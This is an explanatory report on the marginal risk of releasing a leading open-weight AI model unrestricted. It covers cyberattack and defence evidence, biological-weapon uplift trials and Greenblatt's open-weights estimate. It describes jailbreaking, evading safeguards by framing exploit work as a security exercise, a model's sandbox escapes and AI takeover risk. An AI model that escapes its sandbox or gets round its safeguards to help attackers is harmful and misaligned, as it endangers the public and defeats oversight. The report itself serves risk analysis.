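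The researchers listed several reasons for caution. They had limited training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. Their tests covered individual steps, mostly through harmless substitutes, and some results were uncertain by several points. They also hadn't given the rival open models the same malicious training, so they understated what attackers could already do and may have exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. These errors could make the added danger look too small or too large, and the study doesn't show which effect is greater.

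The study is useful as a historical record, but its baseline is long out of date. By December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, had matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks. Those networks differ from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't comparable, but downloadable models have plainly improved a lot. A developer who repeated the study now could release a model far more capable than gpt-oss and still report little marginal risk.

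Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any clear jump, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as added risk. OpenAI also can't take the model back, because people already have copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at more than 3 million a month.

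Testing designed for open weights remains rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed standards, and most met none.

### A model with no equal

Developers often defend a release by arguing that others already offer something similar. Williams and colleagues list conditions for this argument to hold for deliberate misuse. Attackers must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. These conditions presuppose that a comparable model exists, so the argument fails if the new model is much more capable than every public system.

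A defender of the release might reply that leading closed models already have much of the skill and that people can jailbreak them. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that closed models are safe. For example, an attacker might have a 2% chance of success with the best open-weight model and a 6% chance with a jailbroken closed model. If they can jailbreak the closed model one time in ten and otherwise use the open-weight one, their overall chance is 2.4%, and an unrestricted model as skilled as the closed one raises it by 3.6 percentage points. If they can jailbreak it nine times in ten, their chance is already 5.6%, and the unrestricted model adds only 0.4 points.

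The better the safeguards on existing models work, the more danger an unrestricted release adds. Fable 5's resistance to universal jailbreaks so far suggests that these safeguards are closer to always working than to never working. If the new model is also stronger than the closed ones, with a 10% chance of success compared with their 6%, releasing it adds 4 percentage points even if their safeguards never work.

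The benefits (B) may also be larger, because defenders without access to Mythos would gain a tool they could not get elsewhere. The balance between attackers and defenders differs so much between fields such as hacking and biology that the calculation has to be done separately for each field.

Any such calculation would be very uncertain, because nobody has seen what happens after a release of this kind. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

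The first release would also change the baseline for the next one. A second developer with an equally strong model could truthfully say that others already offered one, and the formula would assign that developer almost none of the danger. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, the safety policies of at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. One unrestricted release could therefore give several companies a reason to loosen their safeguards.

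### Testing by distance from the frontier

A framework from November 2026 makes the amount of testing depend on how a model compares with the best closed ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, wrote it for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3. They recommend three levels:

| Capability of the open-weight model | Recommended testing and oversight |
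|---|---|
| Above the best closed models | The most intensive testing before release, an audit by outsiders, and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Level with them | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below them | Simplified tests and self-governance by the industry and community |

A leading open-weight model with fewer restrictions would fall in the top row. Developers should test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make from the weights, and treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Tse and colleagues also sort models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards. Developers can fully release a green model. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, for example to vetted researchers first. A red model has crossed a fixed danger line, and its developer should suspend the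 release.

The top row includes continuous monitoring, which developers can't fully carry out on downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs instead, such as altered versions that people post publicly. Most of the protection for the strongest open-weight models must therefore come from testing and decisions before release.

The bottom row has a different weakness, because the level of capability that counts as "well below" the frontier rises every few months. If closed models keep improving, an open-weight model as skilled as Mythos 5 will eventually qualify for simplified tests, even if hospitals and water companies are no better protected than they were when Anthropic restricted that model in June 2026. The red lines should catch such a model if its skill is still dangerous. Tse and colleagues also advise developers to review periodically whether the build-up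 of capability calls for a different threshold. But a developer that runs only simplified tests may not discover that its model has crossed a red line.

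## What would it change in computer attack and defence?

Attackers and defenders of computer systems both look for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let someone do what the software's makers never intended. An attacker who finds one only has to build a working attack, called an exploit. A defender who finds one has to report it to the software's maintainers, who must check the report, write a fix (a patch) and release it. The owner of every affected machine then has to install the patch.

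Attackers and defenders race over a software flaw in two stages. At first nobody has published the flaw, and the maintainers may not know it exists, which makes it a zero-day. Whoever finds it first can repair it or exploit it, so a model that speeds up the search helps the side that gets the model first. The second stage begins when the maintainers publish a fix, which shows attackers where the flaw was. Machines stay open to attack until they get the fix, a period security researchers call the patch gap.

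Attackers used to need weeks of specialist work to turn a fix into an exploit, which gave most owners time to update. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, give the example of WannaCry, a 2017 attack that came 59 days after the fix for the flaw it used. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 such exploits took a month or more to appear.

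A head start for defenders can therefore help attackers too. Defenders with a strong model produce many fixes, and each fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, which they may need only a weaker model to exploit.

### Test results

In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. The model was much worse at exploiting them. InfoQ (2026) reported that it succeeded in two cases, after hundreds of attempts that cost about $4,000. The exploit Ben Asher and colleagues describe worked only in a test environment.

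By late April Mythos Preview had found 271 flaws in the same browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed them. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the flaws were of kinds human researchers had been finding in browsers since 2014. Mythos Preview differed in how many it found. The two models' searches were separate efforts, so the counts don't measure exactly how much better the newer model was.

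Mythos Preview could also exploit the flaws it found. In one case, it built an exploit for forging certificates, the digital documents that prove a website is genuine. Anthropic said an attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked legitimate. The maintainers have since fixed that flaw.

AISI tracks progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The newer estimate implies that the length grows about 5.9-fold in a year, rather than about 2.8-fold.

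Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend predicted. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that both solved nearly 100% of the longest tasks, so those tasks could no longer be used to measure the limits of their ability. AISI said it was unclear whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a new, faster trend.

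AISI also tested the models on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Mythos Preview was the first to complete both ranges in that round. It finished "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and "Cooling Tower", a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

These ranges were easier to attack than a well-defended network. AISI acknowledges that they had no human defenders responding to the intrusion and no penalty for setting off alarms. Each attack also began with the model already inside the network. The results therefore better indicate what a model could do to a neglected network than to a bank with a security team on duty.

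Newer models have since improved on these results. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic had measured better vulnerability discovery in Mythos 5.2. Attackers can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a good deal of hacking ability, and a stronger model with fewer restrictions would give them more.

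### Attacks built from published fixes

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how fast models could turn a security fix into an exploit. They gave six models 18 Firefox security fixes, with three attempts at each. The models had the changed code and builds of the affected component from before and after the fix. Mythos Preview produced exploits for 8 of the 18 in about 12 hours. It finished the first in just under an hour, when the repaired version of Firefox was still 18 days from release. Opus 4.8 produced exploits for two.

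The researchers then tested models on 21 flaws in Windows, where the source code isn't public and the work is harder. Mythos Preview built 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. No other model built any. Even a well-run group of Windows computers typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of its machines and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

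The Firefox test used one component of the browser by itself, without the protections around it. A criminal would also have to choose targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues had also turned off Anthropic's safeguards, so the test measured what the models could do without the restrictions a customer would face.

Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, published in October, removed two of these limits by using GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, and by attacking the whole browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises the results.

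Mozilla publishes the code of its fixes before it ships them to users, and describes them as ordinary improvements. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a Firefox version, some simple tools and all the information public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. It then worked without help, picking out the security fixes and planning the attack, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

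GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each, and the fastest attempt took 12. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

That price excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, or about $17,000 for each of six versions, when early tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment are included. A criminal starting from nothing would pay for some of that preparation, while one who copied a working set-up would pay closer to $1,000. An organised gang could afford either amount.

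The fixes alone were also not enough, because every attack on the most recent versions needed a second flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so the experiment also made the browser safer. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, although Ament and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

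No safeguard stopped them. They had described the work to the model as a security exercise, and a criminal could just as easily do the same.

A stronger unrestricted model would help attackers less against Firefox than it would have a year ago, because they can already download one that works. It could help them much more against Chrome, where GLM-5.3 failed, and against Windows, on which Epoch AI has not tested open-weight models.

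### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing is the best evidence of what defenders gain from having a stronger model first. Its public figures cover only the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products without announcing what Mythos found.

The table compares Anthropic's figures from May and November. Openwall (2026), which hosts an open-source security mailing list, quoted most of the May figures. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) gives the November figures.

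| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a released fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number still waiting for one roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports and released about three fixes a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the reports already waiting. The actual time should be shorter, because maintainers will reject some reports and fixes always lag behind reports.

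Most of the serious flaws also remained unfixed early in the project. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and maintainers had fixed 75, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Each fix took about two weeks on average, though that figure leaves out the slowest cases if it counts only finished repairs. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

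The harshest assessment comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger. KIberblick found that this count leaves out repairs that appear in Anthropic's summary figures, which include every fix that maintainers released after a report, whether or not they replied to it. The summary figure of 629 is therefore the better measure of repairs.

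VulnCheck's claim about quality is better supported. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of findings checked by outside security firms were real, but the firms had checked only about 17% of the total, and the percentage counts duplicates as real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. They confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. A tool that produces reports faster than people can check them may delay repairs to important flaws.

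VulnCheck also linked 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very dangerous, but the number would also be low if the programme had succeeded and defenders had repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them.

The longer a flaw goes unreported, the more likely it is that somebody else will find it. In June VulnCheck warned that attackers might find some of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Between September and November the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, which may explain part of the sudden rise, but the rise is also consistent with other people finding the same flaws.

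Anthropic gives maintainers a set period before it publishes the details of a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the change takes effect in 2027 and that the reason is the growing chance that someone else will find the same flaw. The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers have good models, but it also puts more pressure on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

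Mozilla's experience was much better, because it employs the people who write the fixes and its browser updates itself. The head start helped most where one organisation could do every step of a repair. In October Anthropic opened its programme to more defenders, with three tiers of access. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still saw repair as the bottleneck.

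### Attacks seen in the world

Two cases from 2026 show what happens when researchers use AI to find a serious flaw in software that runs much of the web.

In July the security company Searchlight Cyber announced a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for building websites. One of its researchers had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to take over a site without a password. According to CyberInsider, the work took the model a little over 10 hours and cost roughly $25. The company held back the details over a weekend so that site owners could update. Other people worked out the flaw from the fix and published their own exploits, and real attacks followed.

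The researcher found the flaw with a $200 subscription, so finding it didn't require a secret model or a downloadable one. An unrestricted release adds less risk for flaws that a restricted model will already help a customer find. In this case the harm came in the second stage of the race, after the fix was public.

The second case, in October, was larger. PHP2Shell was a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. An attacker could have used them to run programs on a server without logging in, and then steal data or alter the site. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models.

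The PHP team planned to release its fixes at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but word got out early. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collected reports from that day of websites in maintenance mode and of rumours that exploits had leaked. One PHP developer said that the only real remedy was to update, which nobody could do until the fixes came out. In the meantime, some organisations temporarily limited access to their sites, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, December 2026).

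Attackers were already trying to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws before the fixes were released. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of the decoy servers Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fixes. The attacker may have seen leaked details or found the flaws independently; the date alone doesn't show which. Several security companies also saw attempts before the release, and widespread activity began soon after it.

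Yet the known damage was limited. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. That early finding is encouraging but not conclusive, because successful break-ins are much harder to count than attempts, and a careful intruder can go unnoticed for months.

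Organisations that could patch quickly did so, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide. However, the official fixes covered only PHP 8.2 to 8.5, and many servers run older versions. Their owners had to upgrade first or find another fix, which takes time, and some may not know which version they have.

The work also fell on people who were already tired. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, describes how a group that handles security reports for JavaScript projects, largely with unpaid volunteers, paused all such work from 17 September to 6 October. It still published 34 vulnerabilities in September, its highest monthly total so far. PHP2Shell arrived about two weeks after the pause ended, in the same week as another widely publicised flaw. If everyone had a stronger model, several such weeks could come close together, and the same people would have to deal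 with them.

There is less evidence of criminals using open-weight models. In June a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Those discussions show interest, but not how many attacks followed or whether the model made them more successful.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced the most serious discovery of 2026. While testing unreleased models, which only their developers can use, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, and banks, websites and software updates rely on a few standard methods.

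The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They believe the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

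Outside experts can't check most of this without the details. However, The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery new and valid after a briefing from the US, and said it concerned algorithms now in use.

A weakness in the mathematics takes much longer to deal with than an ordinary flaw, because every system that uses the method has to switch to another one instead of installing an update with a few corrected lines of code. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching in several years, but now aim for the first half of 2027. Both are rich and know exactly what is wrong, and they still expect to need up to about seven months. A hospital or a small bank will probably need longer.

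If one of these models had been open to everyone without restrictions, its developer could still have kept the discovery secret, but anyone could have used the model to look for the same weakness. Attackers might then have had the method before most organisations started to switch. A developer of a closed model can at least block requests for help with such attacks, and both companies say they are strengthening their safeguards to do that.

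Secrecy will not protect these systems for long if other developers catch up. The companies note that laboratories outside America are also doing research. Both companies found weaknesses separately, within months, which suggests that more than one leading model can do this kind of work, although they did not say whether the weaknesses were the same.

The secrecy also caused confusion. On 2 December the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the same agency, said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Bitcoin owners, for instance, could not tell whether the weaknesses affected the signatures that protect their money.

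The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The worry is fair, since those companies and officials now decide who learns what. But publishing the method before people had switched away from the flawed encryption would have exposed them to any attacker able to follow it. Independent cryptographers could examine the findings in confidence, which would make the knowledge less concentrated without giving attackers the method.

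### Who would gain from wide access?

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the strongest case that defenders could win. It argues that security has favoured attackers until now because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. But a program contains a limited number of flaws. If a model can search all the code cheaply, defenders could find nearly all the flaws, and attackers would lose their advantage. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

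On this view, restricting the best model protects the companies that get access and leaves everyone else less protected. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can write fixes and get them to users quickly.

That condition often fails. Most of the delay in Project Glasswing came from people checking reports and writing fixes, and giving the model to more people who look for bugs would not add maintainers. Supporters of wide access can reply that models will also write and test fixes. The software engineer who writes as jyn thinks they already can, and that the remaining difficulty is getting the fixes installed. A model can do little about machines whose owners never update them or are unable to.

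Mozilla's argument also holds only if the search for flaws eventually ends. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox after Opus 4.6 had found 22, and six months later GLM-5.3 could still combine a published fix with an unknown flaw. Each stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders would need a new head start each time.

Attackers exploited the WordPress flaw, but there were no reports of a wave of break-ins after PHP2Shell, and few of the flaws Anthropic is credited with finding have been seen in attacks. Selected defenders had the strongest models during this period, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen if attackers had equal access from the start.

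The evidence suggests that releasing a much stronger model to everyone at once would favour attackers at first, probably for months. Defenders could shorten that period. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to install. Xiao and colleagues suggest rewriting critical software in programming languages that rule out whole classes of flaw, which would help even against future models.

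The outcome would vary greatly with how quickly each system can be updated. A browser maker could use the model to search its code for flaws on the day of the release and send out the first repairs within a week. Many medical devices and industrial controllers can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods, or only by their manufacturer, and an attacker with the same model could attack them in the meantime.

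## What would it change for biological weapons?

A biological weapon is a germ or toxin that someone spreads on purpose to harm people, animals or crops. Fable 5.2 still passes most research biology questions to a weaker model, mainly to avoid helping anyone make such a weapon. A stronger model that answered these questions for everyone would make it easier to learn how. It would not supply the materials or the laboratory skill, and few people want to start an epidemic.

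### Why knowledge is only one barrier

An attacker needs the intent, a workable plan, materials and equipment, and enough practical skill to carry it out. The skill is hard to get from text. Laboratory workers rely on tacit knowledge, such as how to tell by eye whether a sample is healthy, and people learn this by watching and practising.

In an invented example, 20% of the people who want to make a biological weapon could work out a plan, 10% could get the materials and 5% have the practical skill. If the three are independent, 1 in 1,000 could do everything (0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05). A model that raises the share who could work out a plan to 80% quadruples the danger to 4 in 1,000, although the other barriers still stop almost everyone. If the model also coaches people through the practical work and doubles the share with enough skill, the figure rises to 8 in 1,000.

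A lot therefore depends on whether models can teach practical skill, and researchers can test that safely with harmless materials.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 sessions of four hours. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, so the trial tested less restricted versions of those models.

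The researchers gave participants five tasks that used harmless substitutes to represent the steps of making a virus. Participants had goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

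Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with models also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

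The models were weakest at helping with DNA assembly, where they often suggested the wrong sequences or supplies. Novices may miss such mistakes, though experts can spot them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because the hardest things to learn are easier to see than to read about. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%. The result is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a modest one.

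The trial also cannot show what later models would do. Participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and since then leading models have improved a great deal and people have become more practised at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, especially if someone connects a model to tools that automate laboratory work. But in some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project.

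### Expert-level scores and developers' risk levels

The model's results on written tests are much more alarming. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The biology classifiers were off and the score leaves out questions the model refused, so it measures skill, not the help an ordinary customer would get. The score was about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but the new model did worse than its predecessor on two other biology tests. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in ability.

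Beating specialists on this test does not show that a model can make a novice as capable as a specialist. Several mid-2025 models, including o3, had already outscored expert virologists on it. Hong's participants had access to o3 from the first day, but their success rate did not measurably rise.

Newer tests are designed to be closer to practical work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. If models could direct laboratory robots reliably, a user would need less manual skill, and the Massachusetts trial would be a poor guide to that user's chances of success.

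Developers use such tests to assign each model a risk level. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. By autumn 2026, the two leading American developers treated their best models as able to give that help.

| Developer's level | What a model at this level could do | Judgement in autumn 2026 |
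|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | Mythos 5.1 has reached it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons | Neither Mythos 5.1 nor 5.2 has reached it |
| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol have reached it |

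Anthropic's definitions come from its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which places the model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's rating. He doubts that the models should be rated Critical, the next level up, for biology, but he is not confident of this.

Anthropic also revised its definition of the higher threshold in August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so a model's level can depend on which definition applies as well as on its skill.

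For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams of experts to use the model on two demanding research scenarios. At least 13 of the 16 participants in each said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders thought reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees that this falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but he complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have reached it, and he isn't convinced that the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

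The levels describe what the model can do when its safeguards are off. Releasing a model at CB-1 or High without restrictions would make its help with biological weapons available to anyone. A stronger model might also reach CB-2, which would be worse because existing vaccines and treatments are less likely to work against a new weapon.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) compares a world where anyone can download models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons with one where no such weights are public and closed models have good safeguards. He estimates that the first would have perhaps 100,000 more deaths a year "in expectation", which is the average of the possible death tolls weighted by their probability. In most years nobody would die, but in a very few years millions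 would.

He reasons mainly from COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks that the open models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Exactly 0.1% would give:

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

That is less than a third of his total. To reach 100,000, the probability has to be higher, the pandemics worse, or both.

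| Added chance per year | Deaths per pandemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 |
| 0.33% | 30 million | 100,000 |
| 0.2% | 50 million | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 |

Greenblatt does not say which combination he has in mind, but he stresses that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. For example, a 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths and a separate 0.02% annual chance of 350 million would together average 100,000 deaths a year, with 70,000 of them from the rarer event. Small changes in a guess about the rarest events can therefore change the expected number of deaths several-fold.

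The number of attackers is just as uncertain, and his figure depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent people would try. He worries that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as mass shootings have done. Years without an attack would be very weak evidence that the risk is low, because even an added chance of 0.33% a year would mean only about one extra pandemic of this kind every 300 years.

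The estimate of marginal risk also assumes that people can't already download a model able to provide this kind of help, which may no longer be true. Greenblatt gave o3 perhaps a 35% chance of being able to provide it, and about two months later OpenAI's altered gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. If o3 could provide this help, people have been able to download a similar model since August 2025. Another release at that level would then add far fewer than 100,000 expected deaths, though a much stronger model could still add more.

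### Why he thought the deaths might be worth it

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the yearly loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights are that large, so he would count the release as harmful on those grounds alone.

He still concludes that it would probably do more good than harm, because he is far more worried about people losing control of extremely powerful AI. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, on average across the possible outcomes. Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain a model, remove its refusals and study its inner workings, which could help them make later systems safer. They also let the public see what AI can do.

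The size of those larger risks explains most of his conclusion. Twenty per cent of about 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, or 16,000 times his yearly figure for biological attacks. A release that cut the larger risk by one part in 16,000 would offset a year of the added deaths, and one part in 1,600 would offset ten years. But if open weights instead raised the risk of losing control by the same fraction, for example by helping more groups build powerful AI, the harm would double.

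Greenblatt acknowledges that this is uncertain. He calls such releases "a large tax in blood" and does not campaign for them. He thinks a company that made this choice for everyone else would be acting aggressively. His advice is mainly for people worried about losing control of AI. He thinks they should not spend political effort opposing open models at this level, but should hold companies to their published safety commitments.

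Readers challenged both sides of the calculation. One pointed out that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models of the time and mostly worked with small ones, so publishing the weights of a leading model might bring little of the promised benefit. The reply was that some researchers did use larger models and that more would in future. The objection is serious because Greenblatt's conclusion depends on that benefit. He also accepts that companies could provide much of the benefit by giving outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

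Another reader argued that terrorists seldom try to kill as many people as possible, since they could already do more damage by simpler means. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities as small as his. Others thought his estimate of the death toll was too low, or that he had left out important harms. A series of attacks might make governments worse at handling AI just when they needed to be careful, and a state that couldn't build a leading model might adapt a downloaded one.

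One sceptic rejected the whole debate as self-serving, because the companies that warn about open models also profit from closed ones. This conflict of interest is a good reason to want independent tests, but it does not show that the danger is small.

### Have models reached the levels that would change his mind?

Greenblatt named three capabilities that would probably turn him against publishing a model's weights:

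- It speeds up AI research significantly, perhaps making progress in training methods 1.5 times as fast.
- It can copy itself, keep itself running and adapt without human help.
- It significantly speeds up research on biological weapons, including new ones.

He was less sure about the third than about the first.

Closed models have probably reached the first. Mowshowitz reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI research inside Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast in November 2026, and possibly up to 3 times. This isn't quite the same measure as Greenblatt's, which covers training methods rather than AI research as a whole. OpenAI also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for AI self-improvement, the first model with that rating it had released outside the company. Anthropic, however, decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research,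 which Mowshowitz disputes.

CB-2 is close to the third capability, and Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.2 falls short of it. The biology and research ratings do not measure whether a model can survive and copy itself independently, so the second question remains open.

On the first test alone, Greenblatt's argument now seems to count against publishing the weights of a model stronger than the current leaders. He defended publishing models that could help amateurs but could do little to speed up AI research, and today's leading models both help amateurs and speed up that research. He also guessed that large companies probably wouldn't want to publish weights by this stage. Moonshot's November release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is level with Fable 5.1 on one general index, suggests that they may keep doing so.

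### Screening DNA orders

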